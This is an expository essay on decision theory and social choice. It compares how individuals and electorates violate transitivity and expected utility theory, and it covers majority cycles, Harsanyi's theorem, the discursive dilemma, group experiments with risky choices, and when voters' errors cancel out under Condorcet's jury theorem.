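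Some researchers defend pooling. The psychologist Benjamin Scheibehenne argued that predictions are more reliable when researchers treat individual differences as error and rely on medians and group totals. Regenwetter and colleagues answer that an average may not describe any individual case. The average roll of a die is 3.5, which no roll can produce. They add that it would be foolish to predict that a driver from a randomly chosen country drives in the middle of the road, since people drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others.

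Both sides have a point, because they want to predict different things. An insurer forecasting how many policies it will sell can use a model that describes no single customer, as long as it gets the total right. But expected utility theory is about what one person's choices should look like. To show that people violate it, researchers need evidence about individuals, or a pooled result that could not occur if everyone obeyed the theory.

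### Changing your mind without going in circles

Tversky's experiment on intransitivity may be open to these objections too, even though he analysed each subject separately. He counted a subject as preferring a gamble if the subject chose it more than half the time, which is a majority vote in which each of the 20 occasions counts as one vote.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Transitivity of Preferences* with a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The student doubts her rationality, but she prefers whichever place is closer to where she is teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and the places rank differently by distance from each building. Her preferences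 are transitive on any given day, and the cycle appears only when her choices are pooled across days.

They propose a mixture model for such cases. The person has some transitive ranking in mind at every moment, but the ranking can change from one moment to the next. The probability of choosing a over b is then the total probability of all the rankings that put a above b. This allows majority cycles, but it does not allow everything. For any three options, the probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

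P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

If someone ranks a over b 90% of the time and b over c 90% of the time, both rankings must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, a ranks above c. So a second adviser who has the same two 90% rates but chooses a over c only 70% of the time can't be using a changing but transitive ranking, even though his majority choices are transitive. With up to five options, choice probabilities fit the mixture model if and only if they satisfy every triangle inequality.

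The choices of Tversky's first subject come close to fitting transitive rankings. If the subject's rankings were always transitive, the four preferences between neighbouring gambles (75%, 85%, 80% and 85%) would all hold together at least 25% of the time, so the subject would choose a over e at least that often. The subject chose a over e in three choices out of 20 (15%), instead of at least five. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance could easily produce a violation this small.

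Six of Tversky's eight subjects broke at least one triangle inequality, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them and borderline for another. This is weak evidence of intransitivity, especially since Tversky had selected these eight because they seemed intransitive. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that the evidence was weaker than Tversky thought even by his own majority criterion. When they redid his statistics with the correct distribution, only one of his violations remained significant. Regenwetter and his co-authors found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

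They also ran a new experiment with 18 Illinois undergraduates, whom they did not screen. They used three sets of five gambles. One set used Tversky's prizes, updated to 2007 dollars, another had cash gambles that each paid $8.80 on average, and the third offered gift certificates for things like sandwiches and movie rentals. Each student faced all ten pairs in each set 20 times, mixed with about 200 distracting choices that made it hard to remember earlier answers. One randomly chosen decision counted for real.

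Seventeen of the 18 students made choices consistent with the mixture model in all three sets. The remaining student violated it significantly for both sets of cash gambles but not for the gift certificates. Two significant results in 54 tests is no more than one would expect by chance, though chance is a less convincing explanation when both come from the same person. The test was not especially lenient, since it detected 76.6% of the 1,000 randomly chosen violations that Regenwetter and his co-authors simulated.

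Their reanalysis of older experiments, which had pooled choices across participants, gave a similar result. Of 107 data sets, 12 broke the inequalities, four of them significantly. Chance alone could account for about five significant violations.

Passing the test does not prove that a person has transitive preferences, though. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice passes it perfectly, because a person who was equally likely to hold any ranking would also choose each option half the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that random ways of choosing among three options produce transitive choices fairly often, and in one case they analyse, the chance of a cycle is at most 1 in 16. So cycles may be rare even when people have no settled preferences.

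### Birnbaum's objections

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that majority choices are a poor test of transitivity, but thinks that the triangle inequality has the same flaw. Both tests look only at how often a person chooses one option over another, not at which choices occur together. He gives the example of two people who each make all three comparisons in 100 rounds:

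| | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in each round | ABC 33 times, CAB 33 times, BCA 34 times | A over B, B over C and C over A 66 times, the reverse cycle 34 times |
| A over B | 66% | 66% |
| B over C | 67% | 66% |
| C over A | 67% | 66% |

Hugo is transitive in every round and Iris in none, but their percentages are almost identical and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality. A researcher can tell them apart only by looking at each round as a whole. Nobody can do this for Tversky's subjects, because the necessary records no longer exist.

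Birnbaum also questions the test's assumption that every answer is an independent draw from the same set of rankings. When he compared the rounds in the Illinois experiment, he found that 15 of the 18 students gave less similar answers in rounds that were further apart. If the answers were independent, this should have been true of only about half the students. Their preferences may have drifted during the experiment.

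He prefers what he calls a true-and-error model. A person has one set of true preferences within a block of trials, transitive or not, and sometimes makes a mistake. Suppose a person has probability p of truly preferring a safe gamble and makes an error with probability e. If the same choice appears twice in a block, then

P(safe both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

and the person gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). If people change their answer 18% of the time, for instance, the error rate is 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Repeating a question therefore allows researchers to estimate how much of the inconsistency is error.

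In an earlier study by Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez, 327 people answered each question twice. On one pair of gambles, 22% switched, whereas about 45% would have switched if the two answers had been independent. The pooled answers therefore violate the assumption of independence, as expected when people have different tastes, but this does not show that one person's repeated choices violate it.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, defend the assumption for the Illinois students in *Reply*. They counted how often each student switched from one answer to the next across the 20 answers to each pair. Too few or too many switches would suggest that the answers were not independent. Only about 3% of the 540 tests were significant, which is less than the usual rate of false alarms. They also criticize two tests that Birnbaum published in 2012. The false-alarm rates of these tests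 were unknown and, in their simulations, seemed to vary with the choice probabilities. Birnbaum had applied the tests to only one of the three sets of gambles, and the results did not replicate on the other two.

Cha and colleagues are right that drift does not by itself undermine the mixture model. If a person satisfies the triangle inequality at every moment, the average over time will satisfy it too. But this does not help with Iris, because the average can satisfy the inequality when the individual moments do not. Their test of independence uses only 20 answers at a time, so it could easily miss a gradual change that would be visible across all of a student's choices.

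One student, Participant 4, chose the bigger prize 80%, 85% and 90% of the time in three pairs of neighbouring prizes, but chose the smallest of those four prizes over the biggest 80% of the time. This was the kind of cycle Tversky had described. If the student's ranking had changed between rounds but always been transitive, the student should have chosen the biggest prize over the smallest at least 55% of the time, not 20%. The whole cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. Birnbaum calculates that this would be significant if these had been the only four gambles. But the student saw five gambles, so there were five ways to pick four of them, and Birnbaum leaves open whether the cycle was real. The overall test of the student's choices was not significant.

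The two sides disagree much more about method than about how people choose. Birnbaum calls the evidence against transitivity "underwhelming", and he and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% of their participants were truly intransitive in one set of three choices. Birnbaum suspects that a few of Tversky's subjects really were intransitive, but perhaps only because two slices of a disc looked the same size to them.

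He also has direct evidence against the kind of rule that Tversky thought they were using. In one pair of gambles, both options gave a 5% chance of the first prize:

- $4.25, otherwise $3.25
- $7.25, otherwise $1.25

Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that 95% of people preferred the first option. When both chances were 95% instead, only 7% preferred it. Someone who compares one feature at a time and ignores any feature on which the options are equal should choose the same way in both cases. Someone using the priority heuristic, for example, would pick the first option both times because its smaller prize is $2 higher. Most people evidently take the chances into account, and pooling can't explain a drop from 95% to 7%.

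### One person as an electorate

Social choice theory usually assumes each voter has a single fixed ranking. Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, point out that this ignores how much people's choices fluctuate, even over short periods. They treat one person's repeated choices as the votes of an electorate, and look for majority cycles and for disagreement between the Condorcet and Borda winners.

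Such a disagreement would make it unclear what the person really wants. Suppose that someone ranks three gambles XYZ on 12 occasions out of 20 and YZX on the other eight. In repeated comparisons, X beats both Y and Z by 12 to 8, so it is the Condorcet winner. But Y beats Z all 20 times, so the person chooses Y 28 times in total and X only 24 times. The Borda count, which adds up these choices, picks Y. Because the two methods disagree, a psychologist who wants to report this person's favourite gamble has to choose a voting rule, as a country does for its elections.

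Majority cycles within a person seem uncommon, at least for the gambles researchers have used. Birnbaum notes that in a companion analysis by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, most cases satisfied both the triangle inequality and Tversky's majority criterion. None of the 18 students showed the complete pattern of cycles that Tversky had reported. So for transitivity, the evidence for the supposed contrast between incoherent individuals and coherent electorates is rather weak.

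### What pooling cannot explain

The Allais pattern is much harder to dismiss as an effect of pooling. Under expected utility theory, a person at any given moment prefers B to A in Kahneman and Tversky's problems if and only if they prefer D to C. So even if people differ from one another and change their minds, the pooled share choosing B should equal the share choosing D, apart from sampling error and mistakes.

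This comparison tests the independence axiom in the way the triangle inequality tests transitivity. If everyone in a group obeys the axiom, their pooled choices will pass the test, given a large enough sample. The choices of Tversky's first subject were ten percentage points outside the limit for transitivity. Those of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents were 65 points away from what independence requires, which is too far for noise to explain.

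The same reasoning applies to the disease problem, even though different people saw the two wordings. If wording made no difference and the groups were otherwise alike, about the same share of each group would have chosen the certain option. The shares differed by 50 percentage points, so at least about half of the respondents would have answered differently under the other wording.

The Japanese twin study, Nielsen and Rehbeck, and Slovic and Lichtenstein all looked for contradictions between answers from the same person, so their evidence does not rely on pooled choices.

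Looking at individuals changes how widely the findings apply. About half of the respondents in the twin study did not contradict the theory. In 2008, Birnbaum collected a set of choice patterns that cumulative prospect theory cannot explain, and Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that 57% of people show the whole combination. The psychologist David Kellen calculated that the share would be 68% if people made errors 30% of the time. Both figures are majorities, but a description of how "people" choose would still be wrong about a large minority.

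## Are voters and electorates held to the same standard?

Many people violate the independence axiom, while majorities in real elections rarely cycle. These findings do not show that electorates are more rational than voters, because researchers compare individuals with a norm and electorates with a pessimistic prediction, usually one based on the impartial culture.

Individuals also do better than a pessimistic prediction. The Cornell students who returned for a second session started with less than half the inconsistencies that random choice would have produced. Nobody took this as good news about human rationality, because the standard was zero inconsistencies. If researchers held electorates to the same standard, they would treat Oakland's cycle as a failure, however rare such cycles are.

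The best argument that this part of the comparison is fair is that transitivity is a norm for both individuals and groups. Someone could charge a person with cyclical preferences a little for each trade until they are back where they started, and a chair can exploit a majority cycle to get any result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cyclical majority preferences "irrational" in the same sense as a person's, meaning intransitive. But the economist James Buchanan argued in 1954 that only individuals can be rational or irrational, because a group has no preferences of its own. On his view, a cycle only means that three different majorities wanted three different things.

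But if voters and electorates are both judged by transitivity, individuals also seem to do fairly well, as the experiments with repeated choices found. People much more clearly violate independence and change their answers when questions are reworded, and the ballot studies do not test electorates for either failure.

### Three perfect voters

Suppose an electorate could vote on both candidates and lotteries between them. The table gives the utilities of three voters, all perfect expected utility maximisers, for a left-wing candidate L, a moderate M, a right-wing candidate R and two lotteries.

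| Option | Left voter | Centre voter | Right voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Even lottery between L and R | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Even lottery between M and R | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

L and R tie because the centre voter is indifferent between them, and M beats each of them by two votes to one. M is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the candidates do not form a cycle. But the left and right voters both prefer the even lottery between L and R to M, so the lottery beats M by two votes to one.

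No expected utility maximiser could have these preferences. The expected utility of the lottery is the average of the utilities of L and R, so if M is better than both, it must be better than the lottery.

The independence axiom leads to the same conclusion in two steps:

- M beats L. Mixing both half and half with R, the M–R lottery should beat the L–R lottery.
- M beats R. Mixing both half and half with M, M should beat the M–R lottery.

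If majority preferences are also transitive, M should beat the L–R lottery, but it loses. So this electorate can't satisfy both independence and transitivity, and the votes in the table show that transitivity fails. M beats the M–R lottery and the M–R lottery beats the L–R lottery, both by two to one, as independence requires. But the L–R lottery beats M, which completes a majority cycle.

If every voter satisfies the independence axiom, mixing both options with a third lottery changes nobody's vote, so it can't change the result. A majority vote among expected utility maximisers can therefore never produce the Allais pattern, but it can produce a cycle among lotteries even when there is no cycle among the candidates themselves.

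In *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, Zeckhauser (1969) illustrated the problem with the 101 Club, which has to choose one entertainment for all its members. Fifty are football fanatics, fifty love ballet, and one loves musical comedy. The football fans think the musical is almost as bad as the ballet, and the ballet fans think it is hardly better than football. The musical wins each two-way vote by 51 to 50, but an even lottery between football and ballet beats it by 100 to 1.

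The club can't settle on the lottery either. Suppose the lover of musicals slightly prefers ballet to football. Ballet then beats the lottery by 51 to 50, because anyone who prefers ballet to football would rather have ballet for certain. But the musical beats ballet, so the club is back where it started. Zeckhauser showed that whenever a lottery beats the Condorcet winner, something else beats the lottery.

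Whether a lottery can beat the moderate candidate, M, depends on how much the voters on each side dislike M. In the table, the left voter prefers a lottery between L and R to M if it gives L more than a 20% chance, and the right voter prefers it if it gives R more than a 20% chance. Any lottery that gives L a chance between 20% and 80% therefore beats M. If these two voters had valued M at 0.7 and 0.6, they would have needed a 70% chance of L and a 60% chance of R, which no lottery can provide. With three voters like these, no lottery between L and R beats M if the two utilities add up to more than 1. Zeckhauser described such voters as risk averse and recommended them in a poem at the end of his paper. *A Note on Zeckhauser's "Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives"* (Shepsle, 1970) considers the case in which the candidates themselves already form a cycle.

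Ordinary ballots do not offer choices between lotteries, the kind of choice on which individuals do worst. A left voter who values M at 0.2 and one who values M at 0.7 both submit the ballot LMR, so ranked ballots cannot show whether a lottery would beat the Condorcet winner. Real candidates are something like lotteries, since nobody knows exactly what they will do in office, but a ballot does not record the probabilities the voter had in mind.

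If Kahneman and Tversky's respondents had voted as an electorate, a large majority would have chosen the Allais pattern, which violates expected utility theory. Majority rule does not correct departures from the theory when most people make them in the same direction.

### When a group can obey the theory

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out what a group's preferences must look like if the group is to satisfy expected utility theory. His theorem, as Metschl explains in *Agents in Discord*, starts from three assumptions. Every member satisfies the theory, the group does too, and if all members are indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

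U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, all members are indifferent between them, and so is the group. The group's utility for a lottery can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. An even mixture of two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between theirs for each member, and it must also be halfway between them for the group. The same rule applies to mixtures in other proportions. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, always satisfies this rule.

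With equal weights, the three voters' utilities add up to 1.4 for M and 1 each for L, R and the lottery between them. A group that followed Harsanyi's formula would choose M and have no cycle. In the 101 Club, however, the formula gives a different result from majority rule even without a lottery. If every football and ballet fan values the musical at 0.1, its total is 11, while football and ballet get at least 50 each. The musical is the Condorcet winner, but a group that maximised the sum would not choose it.

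Electing the Condorcet winner every time counts as a success in the ballot studies, but it is not the same as maximising expected utility. Harsanyi's formula also requires the strength of each voter's preferences, which the ballots don't record, and a weight for each voter, which his theorem doesn't specify. Putting every voter on a scale from 0 to 1 with equal weights isn't neutral, because it assumes that all voters have the same amount at stake.

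It is also debatable whether a group should satisfy the independence axiom. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society may care about how it distributes chances. Suppose two equally deserving people need a treatment, but there is only one dose. If society is indifferent about who gets it, the independence axiom requires society to be indifferent between giving the dose to the first person and tossing a coin. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can count unfair treatment as part of the outcome, much as defenders of the theory for individuals count regret. However, the axiom then rules out much less.

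### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given, whereas voters disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. Metschl adapts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob must choose between two options, x and y, whose results depend on which of two states of the world turns out to be true. These are their utilities and beliefs:

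| | Chance of state 1 | x in state 1 | x in state 2 | y in state 1 | y in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Bob | 70% | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 45% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Alice's expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 for x and 5.0 for y. Bob's is 4.1 for x and 6.9 for y. Both prefer y, but a group that averaged their probabilities and utilities would choose x, because its expected utility would be 6 for x and 4.45 for y.

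Even a more sophisticated formula does not completely remove the difficulty. Metschl summarises results by Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish in 1989 and by Philippe Mongin in 1995 about a group that has its own probabilities and utilities, derives them from its members' and always respects their unanimous preferences. Such a group has a kind of dictator in two cases. If no member's probabilities are a weighted average of the others', one member's utilities determine the group's. If no member's utilities are a mixture of the others', one member's probabilities determine the group's.

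Harsanyi thought that rational people disagree about probabilities only because they have different information, so sharing it should remove the disagreement. But groups often have to decide before their members have shared what they know, and the information that would resolve the disagreement may not exist.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should ignore some unanimous preferences. They imagine two men who both want to fight a duel because each is 90% sure of winning. They can't both be right, so their agreement gives society little reason to favour the duel. Gilboa and his co-authors require the group to follow its members' unanimous indifference between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. The group's probabilities are then a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utilities are a weighted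 sum of theirs.

Alice and Bob's agreement has the same weakness as the gentlemen's. If both used the average probabilities and kept their own utilities, Alice would value x at 6.15 and y at 3.75, and Bob would value x at 5.85 and y at 5.15, so both would switch to x. This makes overruling them seem less strange than it did at first. But Metschl points out that members may insist on a unanimous choice even when they know they agree for different reasons, and it's not clear what entitles a planner to refuse them.

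These results make expected utility theory a much harder standard for electorates to meet than for individual voters. A single person can meet it by thinking carefully, but an electorate that disagrees about both facts and values can meet it only by overruling some unanimous preferences or giving one voter special power, however carefully its members think.

### Consistent judges, inconsistent court

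Groups can also contradict themselves when their members aren't ranking options. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. By law, he broke it if the contract forbade a certain action and he took that action.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did he do it? | Did he break the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
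| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but he wins if it votes directly on the conclusion.

The problem is known as the discursive dilemma. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. No procedure for combining judgments on logically connected questions of this kind can do all of the following:

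- accept every consistent set of answers that the members might give
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers for the group
- treat all members alike
- decide each question from the votes on that question alone, using the same rule for all of them

One response is that the court should vote only on the conclusion. Two of the three judges believe that the defendant did not break the contract, and they can have different reasons without contradiction. This works if the group only has to act, but a court must usually explain its decision, and later courts may rely on its answers to the separate questions. Pettit also gives the examples of expert committees, which have to justify their recommendations, and political movements, whose members may leave if the movement's positions are inconsistent.

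Electorates that vote in referendums face a similar problem. Suppose a third of the voters want higher spending and a balanced budget without tax cuts. Another third want tax cuts and a balanced budget without higher spending, and the rest want higher spending and tax cuts and don't mind a deficit. If higher spending and tax cuts together make a deficit unavoidable, each group's views are consistent, but higher spending, tax cuts and a balanced budget will each win two-thirds of the vote, even though all three can't be achieved together. Checking each vote for majority cycles would not reveal this inconsistency, since each vote has only two options.

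### Small groups choosing between gambles

Experimenters can give groups the same gambles as individuals, which is fairer than comparing gambles with ballots. These groups usually have two or three members, who can talk to each other.

Groups seem better than individuals at avoiding plain mistakes. Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people choose the better of two chances to win the same prize. In their main task, each side of a screen held six cards, in one of two equally likely arrangements. In the first, the left side had four black cards and two white ones, and the right side had six black. In the second, the left side had two black cards and four white ones, and the right side had six white. Students drew a card from the left and put it back, found out which colour would pay, and then chose a side for a second draw from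 the same arrangement.

Suppose black pays and the first card was black. The chance that the right side is all black is now 2/3, so a draw from the right wins with probability 6/9. A draw from the left wins with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, so the student should switch to the right. If the first card was white, the student should stay on the left, where the chance of winning is 4/9 rather than 3/9. In the simplest task, students just chose between a 5/9 and a 6/9 chance of winning $2. The table shows how often they made the wrong choice.

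| Task | Individuals | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 29.4% | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| Direct choice | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0% |

The difference between individuals and pairs on the card task was not statistically significant, but groups of three did much better than either. Majority voting alone can't explain this, because a majority of three people with the individuals' error rates would have been wrong more than 20% of the time, so discussion probably helped. But if anyone who saw the right answer had always convinced their partner, pairs would have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

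This experiment did not test the independence axiom. Expected utility theory requires people to choose the better chance of the same prize, but so do many of its rivals, and one person can show another why that choice is right. Nobody can prove in the same way that a person should take the safer option in the Allais problem.

The results for independence are much less favourable to groups. Most of the experiments use common ratio problems, in which the second choice cuts both chances of winning by the same proportion, as when Kahneman and Tversky cut both to a quarter. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, found that pairs and individuals had very similar patterns of inconsistency. With one exception, they also found no sign that taking part in a group made people more consistent themselves.

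For *An experiment on risky choice amongst households*, Bateman and Munro recruited 76 cohabiting couples who had been together for 11 years on average. Partners first chose separately, then predicted each other's choices, and finally chose together. In one common ratio problem, the share of individuals who took the safer option fell from 78% to 54% when the chances of winning halved. For couples choosing together, it fell from 94% to 59%. This comparison assumes that couples treat their money as shared, since the prizes sometimes went to different partners. But all ten comparisons of joint choices went in the direction that expected utility theory can't explain, and eight were statistically significant.

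Couples were also more cautious when deciding together than when deciding separately. Some chose the safe option jointly after both partners had chosen the risky one alone, and a few participants mentioned fear of recrimination.

Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh (1999), in *Teams Take the Better Risks*, gave 16 individuals and 16 teams of three the same tasks, all for real money. These are the numbers who made no inconsistent choices:

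| Test | Individuals (of 16) | Teams (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | 4 | 2 |
| Choosing one gamble but pricing the other higher | 5 | 1 |
| The same payoffs as gains or losses | 4 | 12 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Teams seem to have noticed that losing part of an initial payment was the same as winning less in the first place. When one gamble had both a higher average payout and less risk, teams chose it 73% of the time and individuals 56%. Again, teams did better where a member could point to an argument the others would accept.

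*Joint Decisions and the Allais Paradox*, a student thesis, reports that pairs violated expected utility theory significantly less often than individuals on Allais and common ratio problems. It used small, hypothetical payouts, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with real money.

Most of these experiments cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of counting votes. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) separated the two in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, where 156 students chose alone, then in most cases in groups of three, and then alone again. The researchers compared the groups' decisions with those that a majority vote on the members' earlier answers would have produced.

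Discussion helped when one gamble was better but the layout made this hard to see. Under majority rule, the share of correct choices rose from 42.9% to 63.8%, while for students who worked alone throughout it rose from 42.6% to 48.7%. The gain came mainly from groups in which someone explained why one gamble was better, and it lasted when members went back to choosing alone.

In the common ratio problems, majority rule raised the share of choices that followed the usual inconsistent pattern, with the safe option chosen first and the risky one second, from 38.9% to 56.2%. Requiring unanimity gave a similar result. The groups produced this pattern about as often as simulated votes on their members' earlier answers did, so the increase came from combining the answers rather than from discussion. The increase did not last when members chose alone again.

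Baillon and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose 30% of people choose the safe option both times, 30% choose the risky option both times, and 40% choose safe and then risky. Only the last group violates the theory, so 60% of people satisfy it. But 70% choose the safe option in the first problem, and 70% choose the risky one in the second. If random groups of three vote on each problem by majority, they will choose safe and then risky 56.8% of the time, and a large electorate will almost certainly do the same.

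An electorate can also be consistent when most of its members are not. If 40% choose the safe option both times, 30% choose safe and then risky, and 30% choose risky and then safe, most people violate the theory. But 70% choose the safe option in each problem, so a large electorate will almost certainly be consistent. This requires the members' violations to go in opposite directions and roughly balance. In the common ratio problems, about 41% of the students' first answers were safe and then risky, and only about 8% were the reverse. A vote among all the students would have violated the theory, choosing the safe option by about 70% to 30% and then the risky one by about 63% to 37%, even though about half of their own pairs of choices satisfied it.

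## When do voters' errors cancel out?

The students' violations of expected utility theory would not have cancelled in a vote because most of them went in the same direction. Direction matters just as much when voters are wrong about facts. If some voters overrate a candidate and others underrate the same candidate, the electorate may judge the candidate correctly, but it won't if nearly everyone overrates the candidate.

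### The jury theorem in numbers

Suppose voters choose between two options by majority vote, and each voter independently has probability p of picking the better one. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger electorate is more likely to choose the better option if p is above one half, and less likely if p is below one half. The table shows how much the size of the electorate matters in this case.

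| Voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Adding two voters to an electorate shows why size helps. They can change the result only if the others split by a single vote. All the other votes then cancel in pairs except one, which is right with probability p. The new voters correct a wrong decision with probability (1 − p)p², by both being right, and spoil a right decision with probability p(1 − p)², by both being wrong. The first probability is larger exactly when p is above one half. At 55%, the two probabilities are 13.6% and 11.1%, so the extra voters are slightly more likely to correct the decision than to spoil it, and these small gains add up. With 1,001 such voters, the better option has an expected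 lead of 100 votes, while chance typically moves the lead by only about 32.

The theorem compares the majority with a typical voter, so an expert may still do better. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 83% of the time, and the group would do better to let the expert decide.

### The miracle of aggregation

Many voters know so little about politics that even a 55% chance of choosing the better option may seem optimistic. According to an argument often called the miracle of aggregation, this need not matter, because uninformed votes can cancel out and leave a few informed voters to decide the result.

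Suppose that 500 of 10,001 voters know which option is better and the other 9,501 toss coins. The average voter is right only 52.5% of the time. The better option needs 5,001 votes to win and already has 500, so it needs 4,501 from the coin tossers. On average it gets about 4,750 of their votes, with a standard deviation of 49. It therefore loses only about once in seven million elections, which makes the electorate as a whole almost as reliable as the 500 informed voters.

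Now suppose that the uninformed lean slightly towards the worse option, perhaps because its name is more familiar. If each of them votes for it with probability 52.6% instead of 50%, its expected lead among them is

9,501 × (0.526 − 0.474) ≈ 500 votes.

A shared lean of about 2.6 percentage points is therefore enough to cancel all the informed votes and make the election a toss-up. With a lean of three points, the worse option wins about three times in four, and it would win almost every time if the electorate were a hundred times larger with the same proportions.

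The miracle of aggregation requires the mistakes of ignorant voters to be very nearly balanced, so it is not enough to show that voters are ignorant or that a few are well informed.

### Copied mistakes

Errors can also fail to cancel because voters make them together. Suppose that, of the 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, 101 vote as the same newspaper recommends, and it is also right 55% of the time. Each voter is still as accurate as before, but when the newspaper is wrong, the better option starts 101 votes behind. Overall, the majority is now right only 71% of the time instead of 99.9%. If 201 voters follow the newspaper, the majority is right about 55% of the time, no more often than the newspaper.

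Correlation can also help. Suppose three voters are each wrong about a different third of all questions. Each is right only two-thirds of the time, but at least two of them are right about every question, so their majority never makes a mistake.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical results on such cases. Strong positive correlation between votes can keep a majority's accuracy from approaching certainty, however large the electorate is. Large electorates can still be reliable if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes move together, becomes small as the electorate grows. Each voter's accuracy and the correlation between each pair of votes are not enough to determine the majority's accuracy, because the same figures can fit different patterns among groups of three or more voters.

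A simulation in *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) shows how much a bloc can reduce a group's accuracy. Twenty agents with correlated errors and four with independent errors rated a set of candidates. On a scale where a random winner scores 50%, a single agent scored 85%, and giving all 24 agents equal weight scored 88%. The best rule, which allowed for the correlations, scored 95%. Equal weighting gave the 20 correlated agents most of the influence, although together they provided little more information than one of them alone.

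Voters can make a group's decision worse by following the same source, even when doing so is sensible for each of them. If 15 committee members are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 89% of the time. An expert who is right 70% of the time is more accurate than any one member, but if they all follow the expert, the committee is right only 70% of the time. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) reports a similar problem in the laboratory. Committee members received private information and saw an expert opinion that was more accurate than any one member's information. They could in theory have made better decisions by using both, but the expert had too much influence, and the committees lost much of the benefit of their private information.

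### The case for a rational public

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made the best-known empirical case for cancellation in *The Rational Public* (1992). They had to deal with an awkward finding from the 1960s, when another political scientist, Philip Converse, reported that many Americans gave different answers to the same policy question two years apart, almost as if at random.

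Page and Shapiro studied the public as a whole, using about fifty years of American polls that included more than 1,000 policy questions pollsters had repeated in the same words. On more than half of these questions, collective opinion did not change significantly. Where it did change, the change was usually modest and seemed a reasonable response to events or new information. They argue that each person has an underlying opinion, but that their answers vary around it for accidental reasons. In a survey of 1,500 people these accidental variations largely cancel, so the total can be stable and meaningful even when individual answers are not.

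This is good evidence that much individual inconsistency is noise. But a misconception that most people share would also be stable from poll to poll, and might change with events in an orderly way. Page and Shapiro recognised that the public can go wrong when everyone receives the same misleading information, for instance from a government that controls what people learn about a foreign crisis. Their data show that the public has real opinions, but polls alone cannot show whether those opinions rest on true beliefs.

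### Economists and everyone else

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues that voters' errors about economics often do not cancel out. He thinks voters are worse than ignorant, because they confidently hold the same misconceptions.

Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey by the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. According to his paper for the Mercatus Center, 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 professional economists answered the same questions about the economy. The two groups gave significantly different answers to 34 of the 37 questions.

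In *Behavioral Political Economy*, Schnellenbach and Schubert (2014) summarise the four biases that Caplan finds in the public's answers. People underestimate the benefits of markets and of trade with foreigners. They care too much about saving jobs compared with raising productivity, and they are too pessimistic about the economy's future.

If the economists are right, the public's errors do not scatter evenly around the truth, and the miracle of aggregation fails. Public spirit makes this worse. In his Cato Unbound essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), based on the book, Caplan accepts that people mostly vote for what they believe is best for society, not for their own material interests. If they voted selfishly, some of their votes might cancel out because their interests conflict. But if most people wrongly think that immigration harms the economy, their good intentions will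 lead them to support the same bad policy.

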